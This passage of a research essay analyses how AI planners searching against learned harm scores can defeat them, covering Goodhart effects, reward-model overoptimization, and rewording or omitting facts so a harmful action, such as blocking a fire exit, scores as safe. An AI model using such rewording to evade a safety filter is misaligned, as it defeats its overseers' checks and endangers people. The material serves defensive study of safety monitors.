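where U is the proxy, V is now the true value of whatever the proxy measures, and X is the error. For a harm score, U would be the score with its sign reversed and V the action's real safety. Assume that V and X are independent and normal, both with mean 0, and with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. The best prediction of V from U is a straight line through the origin, with a slope equal to the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Because V and X are independent, the covariance is just σ_V², so

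E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

The winning score is made up of true value and error in proportion to their variances, σ_V² and σ_X². The highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates has an average proxy value of about 3.85 × √(σ_V² + σ_X²). With σ_V = 1, this is 3.85 × √(1 + σ_X²).

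| σ_X | Proxy value of the winner | Its true value | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.30 | 3.44 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 5.44 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 6.89 |

As the proxy gets worse, the winner's score rises and its true value falls. Even in the last row, though, the winner's true value is well above the average of 0. In this model, the winner is on average worse than its score suggests, but a larger search always raises its expected true value. With σ_X = 1, for instance, the best of 100 has an average true value of 1.77, and the best of 10,000 has 2.72.

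The moral direction of Schramowski and colleagues gave scores that had a correlation of 0.78 with people's answers. The formula multiplies this correlation by 3.85 for the best-scoring of 10,000 phrases, so people would judge that phrase to be 3.0 standard deviations better than average. If the model held for scores this extreme, a planner that simply chose the action with the lowest harm score would be quite safe. But the correlation came from ordinary phrases, and a planner also has to finish its task.

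The same formula shows how much a strong penalty can reduce the time saved. Suppose the warehouse planner has 10,000 equally harmless plans. The time they take varies with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and their harm scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.044, the figure for random directions in the Universal Sentence Encoder's space. At k = 1,000, a difference of one standard deviation in harm score counts as much as 44 minutes. The winning plan beats the average by 174 points, but only 8.5 of them come from time saved. Without the penalty, the planner would have saved 38.5 minutes. The rest of the winning plan's lead comes from its description happening to lie in a direction that gets a low harm score.

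### Heavy tails

This model's conclusion that more search always helps depends on the shape of the error's distribution. If two normally distributed variables have a large sum, both are probably fairly large, because very large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution. With a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, a large sum usually comes from one huge term.

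*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a search that accepts only candidates above a proxy value t. It proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy enough tail, while the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter, then the average true value of the accepted candidates returns to the average of all candidates as t rises, so extreme selection gives no improvement. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted candidates instead grows without bound.

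Two errors with the same standard deviation can affect the choice very differently. Let the true value V be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let the error have a standard deviation of 1.73. If the error is also normal, the formula gives the candidate with the highest proxy value among 10,000 a true value of 1.93. If the error follows a power law, where the chance that it is larger than x in either direction is 1/x³ for x above 1, the largest positive error among 10,000 candidates is typically near 19. That is far above any of the true values, so the candidate with that error wins, and its true value averages about 0.2. With a million candidates, the winner's proxy value is around 90, and its true value averages less than 0.05.

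When a proxy's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the candidates with the highest proxy values tend to be worse than those slightly below them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives the general result that such errors make the proxy and the target negatively correlated among the top values. Normal errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.

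Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. They plotted the models' scores for tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Kwa and colleagues also warn that their favourable theorems require errors to be independent of the true value, which real errors probably are not.

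A cosine can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it lies between −1 and 1, but at a realistic search budget a bounded score can behave similarly. If a description that mentioned the fire exit would score 0.50, omitting the exit produces an error of −0.39, nearly nine times the standard deviation of 0.044. With ordinary chance variation alone, the most negative error among 10,000 candidates is only about −0.17. So if small random errors are mixed with even a few omissions, a search for low scores will find the omissions. Embedding errors seem likely to have this mixed form, given how much a missing fact or an ignored "not" can matter, but the evidence from reward models isn't conclusive.

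### Which variant of Goodhart's law?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional and extremal ways require only that options are selected by their proxy score, so they can affect any planner that searches against a harm score, even one with no goal of exploiting it.

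The formula describes regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error, which happens with every inexact proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, since someone who knows how large the errors are can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. Discounting corrects the expected value but often leaves the choice unchanged, because if every candidate's score is discounted by the same factor, the same candidate still scores highest. The choice can change only when some scores are known to be less reliable than others, which might be true of long plans or vague descriptions.

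In the extremal variant, selection leads to candidates so unusual that the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. People checked the moral direction on short phrases like "helping old people", which are very different from a ten-step plan written in the language of a maintenance log. Because the change can be abrupt, tests on typical descriptions may not reveal it in advance.

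Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy directly without advancing the goal, like a teacher who raises a student's grades without teaching anything. A harmful event normally causes people to write alarming words about it, but changing the words doesn't change the event. This variant applies when the planner can change its own descriptions, but not when engineers have fixed the wording in advance.

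Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with goals of its own. In the most familiar version, the agent knows which metric the regulator will use and exploits it. A planner that only ranks candidates has no such knowledge. But Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their notation, the regulator adds the metric to the agent's existing goal. Engineers do the same when they change the task value V to V − k·s. A penalty can therefore produce a form of adversarial Goodhart without any intent to deceive, because the score is now part of the planner's objective.

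### Measurements on learned critics

The best measurements of over-optimisation come from learned critics, which are models that rate the output of other models. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then generated n answers to a prompt, kept the one with the highest proxy rating, and checked its gold rating.

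They measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from that of unselected ones. For the best of n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the average gold rating followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The rating rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is unusually good evidence for a fitted curve.

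If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold rating peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the rating is still 1.22. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion candidates, because d grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Simply selecting the best candidate therefore over-optimises slowly. Reinforcement learning changes the model that generates the answers, so it can move much further from the starting distribution, although Gao and colleagues caution against using the divergence to compare the two methods.

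Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law to interpret the curve. If the errors were purely regressional, with the normal distributions of the formula above, the gold rating would keep rising with the proxy rating. It fell, so they attributed the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects from models of that period, but they warned that the curve might not hold for models capable of manipulating the proxy.

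Later research has found that this rise and fall is common but not universal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of selection methods and a bounded true reward, the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as selection gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rose and then fell as N increased under ordinary best-of-N selection. This result is valuable because the problems have correct answers, so accuracy can be measured without a second model.

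*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much search a critic can support for a given amount of training data. As in the calculation for 10,000 candidates, its theory starts from the maximum of normal draws. The highest of N draws is at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, which limits what a search of N candidates can gain. M training comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the data impose a similar limit of about √(2 ln 2M). The lower of the two limits applies. If the search budget grows faster than the data can support, the extra search brings no further real improvement and may do damage.

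Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of sampled answers, N, up to 8,192, that gave the best gold rating. That rating grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises by only 40 percent as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They found the same pattern when they added noise to the labels and when they replaced best-of-N with a gentler reweighting of the answers.

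These critics were trained on at least hundreds of comparisons of the quality they rated. A harm anchor may consist of a few dozen example sentences. The embedding model behind it was trained on far more text than that, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but very little of its training concerned the difference between harmful and harmless actions. It would be surprising if such a score could withstand more search than a reward model trained for its task.

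All these results are for independently drawn candidates. Many planners instead use earlier attempts to decide what to try next, for instance by making small changes to the best plan so far. Such a planner can find, in a few hundred steps, plans that independent draws would almost never produce. Wachi and colleagues suspect that this kind of search amplifies a filter's errors more strongly, but neither their theory nor their experiments cover it. One proposed remedy, quantilization, has the planner choose at random from the top few percent of a fixed distribution of candidates, which limits how strongly it selects, no matter how many candidates it examines.

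## How far can the wording move while the action stays the same?

A planner that writes its own action descriptions can reword a description until its harm score falls, without changing the action. How much the score can fall depends on how far the description's embedding can move while the text still describes the same action.

Research on adversarial examples deals with almost the same question. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. With images, "slightly" can mean a small change to each pixel. Words have no such scale, so researchers usually require that the text keep its meaning, and much of this research uses an embedding model to check that it does.

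### Instability and collisions

A similarity model can assign distant vectors to texts with the same meaning, which we can call instability. It can also assign nearby vectors to texts with different meanings, which is a collision. Instability produces misses because some wordings of a harmful action lie near the harm anchor and others lie far from it. A collision between a harmless text and the anchor produces a false alarm. Collisions can also contribute to misses if engineers use embeddings to check that a description still fits the action, since a description whose meaning has changed may pass the check.

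*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) combines the two errors in one formula. For a text x, it takes a list of edits that keep the meaning, such as synonyms, and a list of edits that change it, such as negation, swapped roles or a different quantity. R_inv(x) is the largest distance that any edit on the first list moves the vector, and R_sig(x) is the smallest distance that any edit on the second list moves it. The gap is

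Δ²(x) = R_sig²(x) − R_inv²(x)

If the gap is positive, every listed change of meaning moves the vector further than every listed paraphrase does. Stability alone does not make an encoder useful here, because an encoder that gave every text the same vector would be perfectly stable but have R_sig = 0.

The debate statement that Blair, Procaccia and Tambe used has a negative gap. Its reversal has a cosine of 0.87 with the original, which corresponds to a squared distance (2 − 2cos) of 0.26. The faithful restatement has a cosine of 0.82, which corresponds to a squared distance of 0.36. The gap is therefore at most −0.10, and any distance limit that accepts the restatement also accepts the reversal.

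Ordinary paraphrasing causes some instability. *PTEB* (2025) tests embedding models on standard tasks after a language model has reworded the test sentences. Average scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets, and on some, many models lost 3 to 6 points. Bad paraphrases may account for part of the drop, since people judged only 70 percent of the Hausa rewordings similar enough to the original.

Newer embedding models can be much more stable when the wording changes. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search tool that ranks components of a language model by how well they match a text query. The rankings for two paraphrases of a combined query had a correlation of 0.50 with a small Sentence-BERT model and 0.85 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. This is one specialised use, but it suggests that measurements on older encoders overstate the instability of current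 ones.

Harm scores that are stable on average across paraphrases offer less protection when a planner can choose the wording. Suppose an encoder gives paraphrases of "Throw the boxes onto the walkway" normally distributed harm scores with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of 10,000 wordings will score about 0.33, so a filter with a threshold of 0.30 will usually still block the action. With a second encoder whose standard deviation is 0.08, a difference few people would notice on a benchmark, the lowest score will be about 0.21 and the action will pass.

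### From swapped words to nonsense

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. A similarity limit is supposed to keep the new text close in meaning to the original. To test whether such limits work, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) had people rate passages altered under five cosine limits from 0.95 to 0.99, with 100 passages at each limit and ten ratings per passage. It chose 0.98, the limit at which raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved.

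A limit of 0.98 is strict, and it applied to one version of Sentence-BERT, so the same number may not work for another encoder. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls measuring sentence similarity an open problem with no commonly accepted solution. It therefore counted the altered texts that passed the automatic similarity check separately from those that five human readers, on average, also judged to have the same meaning.

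Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) searched for collisions, which *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* describes as the inverse of adversarial examples because the inputs differ but the model's outputs are similar. Given a target text x and a similarity function S, they searched for an unrelated text c that made S(x, c) as large as possible. They assumed full access to the model, including its parameters, so the search could use gradients, which indicate how the score responds to small changes in the input.

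The search succeeded on four tasks. A model that identifies paraphrases of questions gave the collisions an average confidence of 97 percent. The collisions also moved irrelevant documents from a median search rank of 1,000 to around 10. They ranked first among suggested replies 99 percent of the time, and a summarising model always selected them as the summary. Many of the collisions were gibberish, which a filter for unnatural language could remove. When Song and colleagues required the suggested replies to read more naturally, the replies still ranked first 86 percent of the time.

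All those searches tried to raise a similarity, whereas a planner gains from lowering one. Lowering it should be easier, because only a small region of a space with hundreds of dimensions lies close to any given anchor. A collision has to fall inside that region, while a low harm score only requires the text to fall outside it. If the planner's task is hard, it is because the text must still describe the action. The collision experiments had the opposite requirement and used models from 2020 or earlier, so we can't use their success rates to estimate how often a planner would succeed.

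### A formula for the largest movement

How much freedom does a paraphrase have if one model checks its meaning and another one scores it? Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, derive a formula for this. Their reference model (they call it the proxy) measures whether the meaning has stayed the same. Their target model produces the vector that a classifier uses. A rewording x′ of the text x is acceptable if its reference vector lies within a distance η of the original's, where η is the budget. For reference vectors of length 1, this is the same as a cosine limit:

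cos ≥ 1 − η²/2

A budget of 0.1 means a cosine of at least 0.995. The question is how far an acceptable rewording can move the target vector.

Sentences are discrete, so the theory replaces the real paraphrases near x with a continuous approximation. It represents a small rewording as a list of q numbers, u, where each number is the amount of one kind of change and u = 0 is the original text. For small u, the reference model's vector moves by approximately J_P u and the target model's vector by approximately J_M u, where J_P and J_M are matrices.

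The squared lengths of these movements are then

reference: uᵀBu, where B = J_PᵀJ_P
target: uᵀAu, where A = J_MᵀJ_M

A and B are the local metric matrices. Each one specifies how far a small rewording moves one model's vector, and this distance can differ between the two models. For example, replacing a word with a rarer synonym might hardly move the reference vector but move the target vector a long way.

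The largest movement is the solution of a maximisation problem: make uᵀAu as large as possible while keeping uᵀBu ≤ η². At the maximum the budget is fully used, and the standard method of Lagrange multipliers gives the condition

Au = λBu

for some number λ. Numbers that satisfy this for a non-zero u are called generalised eigenvalues of A and B. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀAu = λη², so the best choice is the largest such number, λ*. The greatest distance that the target vector can move is therefore

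η√λ*

In words, λ* is the highest possible ratio between squared movement in the target model and squared movement in the reference model.

As an example, suppose A is diag(9, 1), the diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1, B is the identity matrix, and η = 0.1. There are two kinds of rewording, u₁ and u₂. The reference model weights them equally, so the budget is u₁² + u₂² ≤ 0.01. The squared movement of the target vector is 9u₁² + u₂², which is largest when the whole budget is used on u₁. The maximum is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, a distance of 0.3. The formula gives the same distance, since λ* = 9 and 0.1 × √9 = 0.3. A rewording within the budget can therefore cross the classifier's boundary if the original text lies 0.25 from it in that direction, but not if it lies 0.35 away.

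The result depends on both matrices. If B were also diag(9, 1), λ* would be 1 and the target could move only 0.1, because the reference model would be just as sensitive to the same rewordings. If B were diag(1, 0.04), the reference model would be nearly insensitive to u₂, so the budget would allow u₂ = 0.5. The target vector could then move 0.5, even though it isn't especially sensitive to that change. If the reference model were completely insensitive to some rewording that moves the target, λ* would have no finite value.

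Moving the vector a long way doesn't always change the classification. A linear classifier computes w · v + b from the target vector v, where w is a direction of length 1 and b is a constant, and its answer depends on whether the result is positive. Only movement along w matters. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the largest such movement is η√Σ_w, where

Σ_w = wᵀ J_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w

In this linear approximation, a rewording can change the answer if and only if η√Σ_w exceeds γ, the distance from the boundary. Σ_w can't exceed λ*. In the example, let J_M = diag(3, 1), which produces the matrix A above. If w points along the sensitive direction, Σ_w is 9 and the movement is 0.3, enough to cross a margin of 0.25. The movement falls to 0.22 if w points halfway between the two directions, where Σ_w is 5, and to 0.1 if w points along the other direction. Neither is enough to cross that margin.

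### The test on financial news

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, a model that classifies sentences about companies as positive, negative or neutral. They used MiniLM, a small Sentence-BERT model, as the reference. They drew 200 sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, all with labels that every annotator had agreed on, and kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly.

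They built the continuous approximation in two ways. One gradually turned each word into a weighted mixture of words. The other used real paraphrases and worked for 185 of the sentences. After they removed near-duplicates and texts too far from the original, a median of 35 paraphrases per sentence remained.

Σ_w has to be below λ*, and it was usually far below. The median ratio of λ* to Σ_w was about 110 with word mixtures and about 30 with paraphrases. In terms of distance, the worst rewording moved the whole target vector roughly 5 to 11 times as far as any rewording could move it along the direction FinBERT uses. An estimate based on λ* alone would therefore greatly exaggerate FinBERT's weakness.

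Σ_w gave a more useful measure, γ/√Σ_w, which is the smallest budget at which the linear model predicts a change of answer. A low value should therefore indicate a vulnerable sentence. In random pairs of one sentence that had a successful paraphrase within the median budget and one that did not, the sentence with the paraphrase had the lower value 91 percent of the time. The rank correlation between γ/√Σ_w and the actual budget needed was 0.58.

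The measure failed to predict the actual distance. FinBERT's score followed the linear approximation only up to a budget of about 0.03, and beyond that it moved less than predicted. None of the retained paraphrases was closer to its original than about 0.25 (a cosine of 0.97), though removing near-duplicates must have excluded some closer ones. The theory was therefore accurate only at distances smaller than those of any retained paraphrase. It predicted that the answer could change for about 97 percent of the sentences, but the actual paraphrases changed it for 39 percent. Every sentence needed a larger budget than the theory had predicted.

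Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculated the rank correlation for 184 sentences, supposedly those for which some paraphrase changed the answer. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 39 percent of 185, unless many of the changes lay outside the budgets in the other experiment.

### Why a failed search proves little

The search also succeeded more often when it had more paraphrases to use. It changed FinBERT's answer for 11 percent of the sentences with four paraphrases per sentence, 31 percent with 25, and 39 percent with all of them. Testing only four would have made FinBERT seem much more robust than it was.

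Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari emphasise the asymmetry between successful and failed searches. A successful search finds a specific text that meets the similarity limit and changes the answer. This proves a weakness without any theory, though the proof is only as reliable as the reference model's judgement of meaning. A failed search proves only that no candidate on its list works. If a search fails on all of 100 independently chosen texts, we can be 95 percent confident that it would succeed on at most about 3 percent of similar texts, but a different search might succeed on far more.

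A failed search would be stronger evidence if its candidates densely covered the possible rewordings. One of the paper's theorems guarantees that, in the linear approximation, a search finds at least 80 percent of the largest possible movement if every point in a slightly smaller region lies within a tenth of the budget of some candidate. But the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with q. For q = 32, the value used for the main results with word mixtures, it is at least 9^32, or about 3 × 10^30, which is too many to search in practice.

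A search guided by the score needs far fewer candidates than a random one, because it only has to search along the direction in which the score falls fastest. A planner that receives a graded score and improves its wording step by step could therefore soon find a miss even if a tester who tried random paraphrases found none, so the tester's failure is very little evidence about what the planner can find.

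### What carries over to a harm score

A harm filter is a linear classifier, as the theory requires, with w = h and b = −t. It blocks a description when h · e − t is at least 0, where e is the description's embedding (scaled to length 1), h is the harm anchor and t is the threshold. Throwing the boxes onto the walkway scored 0.52 against a threshold of 0.30, so its margin is 0.22. In the example with A = diag(9, 1), a budget of 0.1 would be enough to get this description past the filter if the anchor pointed along the sensitive direction, but far from enough if the anchor pointed along the other one. The anchor's direction can therefore make it safe even when the encoder's vectors are easy to move, or unsafe even when they are usually stable.

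The budget is harder to transfer because, in the theory, a reference model limits how far the text can move. A planner that writes its own descriptions has no such limit unless engineers add one, for example by comparing each description with a text from a separate describer. Without a limit, the planner can use any wording, including a false one, and we can learn nothing from η√Σ_w about what it can achieve. With a limit, the formula shows why two encoders are better than one only if they react to different rewordings in similar proportions. The planner remains free to make any changes that the reference model ignores.

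The theory also leaves out misses caused by omitted facts. "Stack the boxes by the rear door" isn't a paraphrase of "block the fire exit" because it contains less information, and a reference model that measured meaning perfectly would reject it as a substitute. But if the robot's describer never wrote the fuller sentence, the model would have nothing to compare the first one with.

The 39 percent and 91 percent figures come from one classifier of short financial sentences and one small encoder, so they should not be read as estimates for harm filters. FinBERT was also trained for its task, whereas a harm anchor may be little more than an average of examples. The linear approximation might hold over a longer or shorter distance for another encoder. It seems reasonable to keep the structure of the argument and the warning about failed searches, and to measure everything else again.

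### When cosine similarity checks the meaning

So far we have assumed that the reference model measures meaning correctly. Collisions are a reason to doubt this, especially when a search can exploit them.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often such a judgement fails. They studied language models that answer questions from a supplied document, and searched for rewordings of a question that made the answer unfaithful to the document. A rewording counted only if a language model confirmed that the original and reworded questions entailed each other. Running that strict check on thousands of candidates would have taken too much computation, so some of their searches used a cosine limit instead and applied the strict check at the end.

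To choose the limit, they ran one of these searches at six settings on two small language models. The table gives the share of questions for which the search found a rewording that seemed to work, and the share for which the rewording still counted after the strict check.

| Cosine limit | Gemma3-1b: found | Gemma3-1b: confirmed | Llama3.2-1b: found | Llama3.2-1b: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
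| 0.75 | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 15.4% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 14.3% | 100% | 8.3% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 7.1% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 92.3% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

At a limit of 0.75, the strict check rejected 93 percent of what the search found for Gemma and 85 percent for Llama. A researcher who relied on cosine alone would have reported 100 percent success for both.

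Even under the tightest limit, 0.99, most of the rewordings found were rejected. Sharma and colleagues give rejection rates of 60 and 67 percent, but those are shares of all the questions. As shares of the rewordings found, which is how they define the rate, they are 75 and 80 percent. The percentages imply only about 12 to 15 questions per setting, so the 93 percent is probably 14 out of 15, and the rise in confirmed successes for Gemma from 6.7 to 20 percent would be a rise from one question to three. These data are good evidence that a search under a limit of either 0.75 or 0.99 returns mostly rewordings that fail a stricter check, but they don't establish that 0.99 is the better limit.

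This probably happens because the search selects for a changed answer, and changing the question is an easy way to change the answer. The search therefore favours rewordings inside the cosine limit whose meaning has shifted. The same selection effect leads a planner to choose the rare actions that a filter misses, but here it exploits errors in the similarity check. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many rewordings inside each limit would fail the strict check without any search, so we can't tell how strong the effect is, and a limit of 0.75 may simply be too loose.

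Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, used a small version of BERT to embed a spam message and a string of meaningless letters, and the cosine between the two was 0.735. A rewording that kept the message's meaning had a cosine of 0.992 with the original, but it changed the answer of a simple classifier they had trained to tell the message from a legitimate one. For that encoder, then, 0.75 is barely above the level of gibberish, and 0.992 doesn't guarantee that a classifier will treat two texts the same way. Cosines from different encoders aren't directly comparable, but an engineer can't tell from the number alone whether 0.75 indicates similar meaning or is close to the score for gibberish.

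Tightening the limit also risks excluding paraphrases. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14, and every paraphrase in the FinBERT test was further than that from its original. If the encoders behave alike, a limit of 0.99 would have excluded all of those paraphrases. The search under that limit still found altered questions that failed the strict check, so the gap would again be negative.

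The strict check also makes errors. Two people applied its criteria to 150 examples, and their agreement with the language model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.68 and 0.64, about the same as their agreement with each other (0.63). One reworded question that Sharma and colleagues present as a successful attack asks for the total number "per share of common stock" instead of the total number of shares, which many readers would call a different question.

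For a planner, the rejected rewordings matter too. Sharma and colleagues discard them because a changed question may deserve a different answer. But when a planner changes a description and keeps the action, the action is as harmful as before. If the new text scores below the threshold, the result is a miss, whether the text is a fair paraphrase or no longer describes the action. The confirmed rates in the table are therefore the better analogy for a system that strictly checks its descriptions against the action, and the much higher rates before the check are the better analogy for one that relies on cosine similarity.

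## What has happened when agents were run against learned harm scores?

A direct test of the argument so far would give a planner a large search budget and a harm filter built on text embeddings, then record what its chosen actions did. Nobody seems to have published such a test, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The nearest experiments come from robotics, where researchers have built safety filters on embeddings of camera images, and from text adventure games, where a learned moral score has steered the player. In most of these experiments, researchers could tell whether an action did harm without relying on the score, by using a simulator, human labels or a spill on a real table.

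### Scoring the predicted result

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. The robot's world model turns a camera image into a vector, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. Repeating the prediction gives a sequence of predicted latent states, called an imagined future. A latent safety filter defines failure as a region of this vector space and blocks actions that lead there.

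Such a filter doesn't need a description of the action, so nobody can lower its score by rewording one, and the camera can capture facts that a describer would have left out. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built one in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* for failures that are easy to see but hard to write as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

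Their filter starts from a classifier ℓ, trained on labelled images, which gives a latent state z a positive number if it is safe and a negative one if it is a failure. By itself this comes too late, because a bag that someone has yanked upwards may be certain to spill before a single sweet has fallen. The filter therefore uses a safety value that looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)}

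Here z′ is the state the world model predicts after action a. The minimum picks out the worst moment in the predicted future, and the maximum reflects the assumption that the robot does its best to avoid that moment.

Suppose a car can drive straight across a forbidden area or swerve around it. The predicted states are rated 0.6, −0.3 and 0.5 for driving straight, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 for swerving. Driving straight averages 0.27, which looks safe, but its lowest rating is −0.3. Averaging the steps of a long plan can hide a harmful step in the same way. The lowest rating for swerving is 0.2, and because the car can still choose to swerve, the starting state has a value of 0.2. If the model is right, a negative value means that the car will fail whatever it does.

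There are too many latent states to calculate V exactly, so Nakamura and colleagues used reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate it and to train a backup policy that picks actions with a high safety value. When the robot is running, the task policy (the program doing the job) proposes actions, and the filter predicts the result of each one. If the value of the predicted result is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

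In one simulated task, an arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In a recorded failure, the classifier detected nothing until step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

The task policy for this job was trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still toppled one in 36 percent of 50 trials. The filter lowered this to 20 percent and raised the share of safe successes from 64 to 80 percent. Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter based on an estimate of the risk of future violations. With that filter, a block fell in 28 percent of trials at one threshold and 22 percent at a stricter one, but at the stricter threshold the robot failed to finish the job in 70 percent of trials.

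The researchers then tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. To make the task policy reliably careless, they trained it to lift the bag by the closed end while the opening was sealed, so nothing fell out during training. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out.

The filter still worked on Skittles bags in unfamiliar colours and with a new background, but it did not prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the M&M's bag as a similar object, but the world model had no data on how such a bag moves. Gaps in the data can also make a filter too strict. When the researchers trained the simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter rated positions as unsafe if only a right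 turn would have avoided a collision.

### A picture of the failure as the anchor

This filter's classifier is tied to one kind of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a harm anchor that the user can change while the robot is in use. The user supplies an image of an unwanted outcome, such as sweets on a particular part of the table. The filter embeds that image and treats any state as a failure if its cosine similarity to the image reaches a threshold. A text harm score uses the same formula, so this experiment is the closest in form to running an agent against one.

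Taking the cosine directly between the world model's own vectors worked badly. A world model's vector has to contain whatever helps to predict the next image, so two vectors can probably be close for reasons unrelated to the failure. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a projector, a small network that turns each latent state into a new vector. For a simulated car, they took pairs of images, calculated a target similarity from the car's true positions (1 for the same place, and less as the distance grows), and adjusted the network until the cosines between the new vectors matched the targets.

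They tested the resulting filters with 50 failure images and started the backup policy at 250 positions from which a perfect driver could have stayed safe. In the table, the filter for one fixed failure uses a trained classifier, and its figures are for that failure only.

| Filter | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated safe | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw vectors | 48.0% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
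| Cosine after the projector | 8.2% | 96.6% | 92.4% |
| Classifier for one fixed failure | 4.1% | 97.1% | 90.8% |
| True positions | 5.0% | 97.7% | 98.8% |

(The first column is what the paper calls the false positive rate. The other figures fit only if "positive" means "safe".)

The raw cosine let through nearly half of the unsafe states. It also passed almost every safe state, so there was room for a stricter threshold, which would have caught more of the unsafe ones. The 40-point gap may therefore overstate how much worse the raw vectors are. The projector's benefit is still large, since it raised the filter's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states, from 76 to 94 percent.

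When Agrawal and colleagues trained the filter with only nine typical failure images and matched each new image to the nearest one, the share of unsafe states rated safe rose from 8.2 to 22.1 percent. When they gave the filter only the projected vectors, for both the current state and the failure, just 50.4 percent of runs stayed safe. The projector had kept the car's position, which determines similarity, but discarded its heading, which the driver needs to steer away. An embedding may therefore measure closeness to failure well but lack information needed to avoid it.

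Using a real robot arm that sweeps objects across a table with a brush, they recorded 30 sweeps that came close to a forbidden region, then replayed them with the filter on. The filter kept the objects out of the region almost all the time. When given an image of a new region between two of the trained ones, it also recognised that danger, which none of three filters built for fixed regions did. The raw vectors, here from the general-purpose image encoder DINOv2, again gave values too poor to use.

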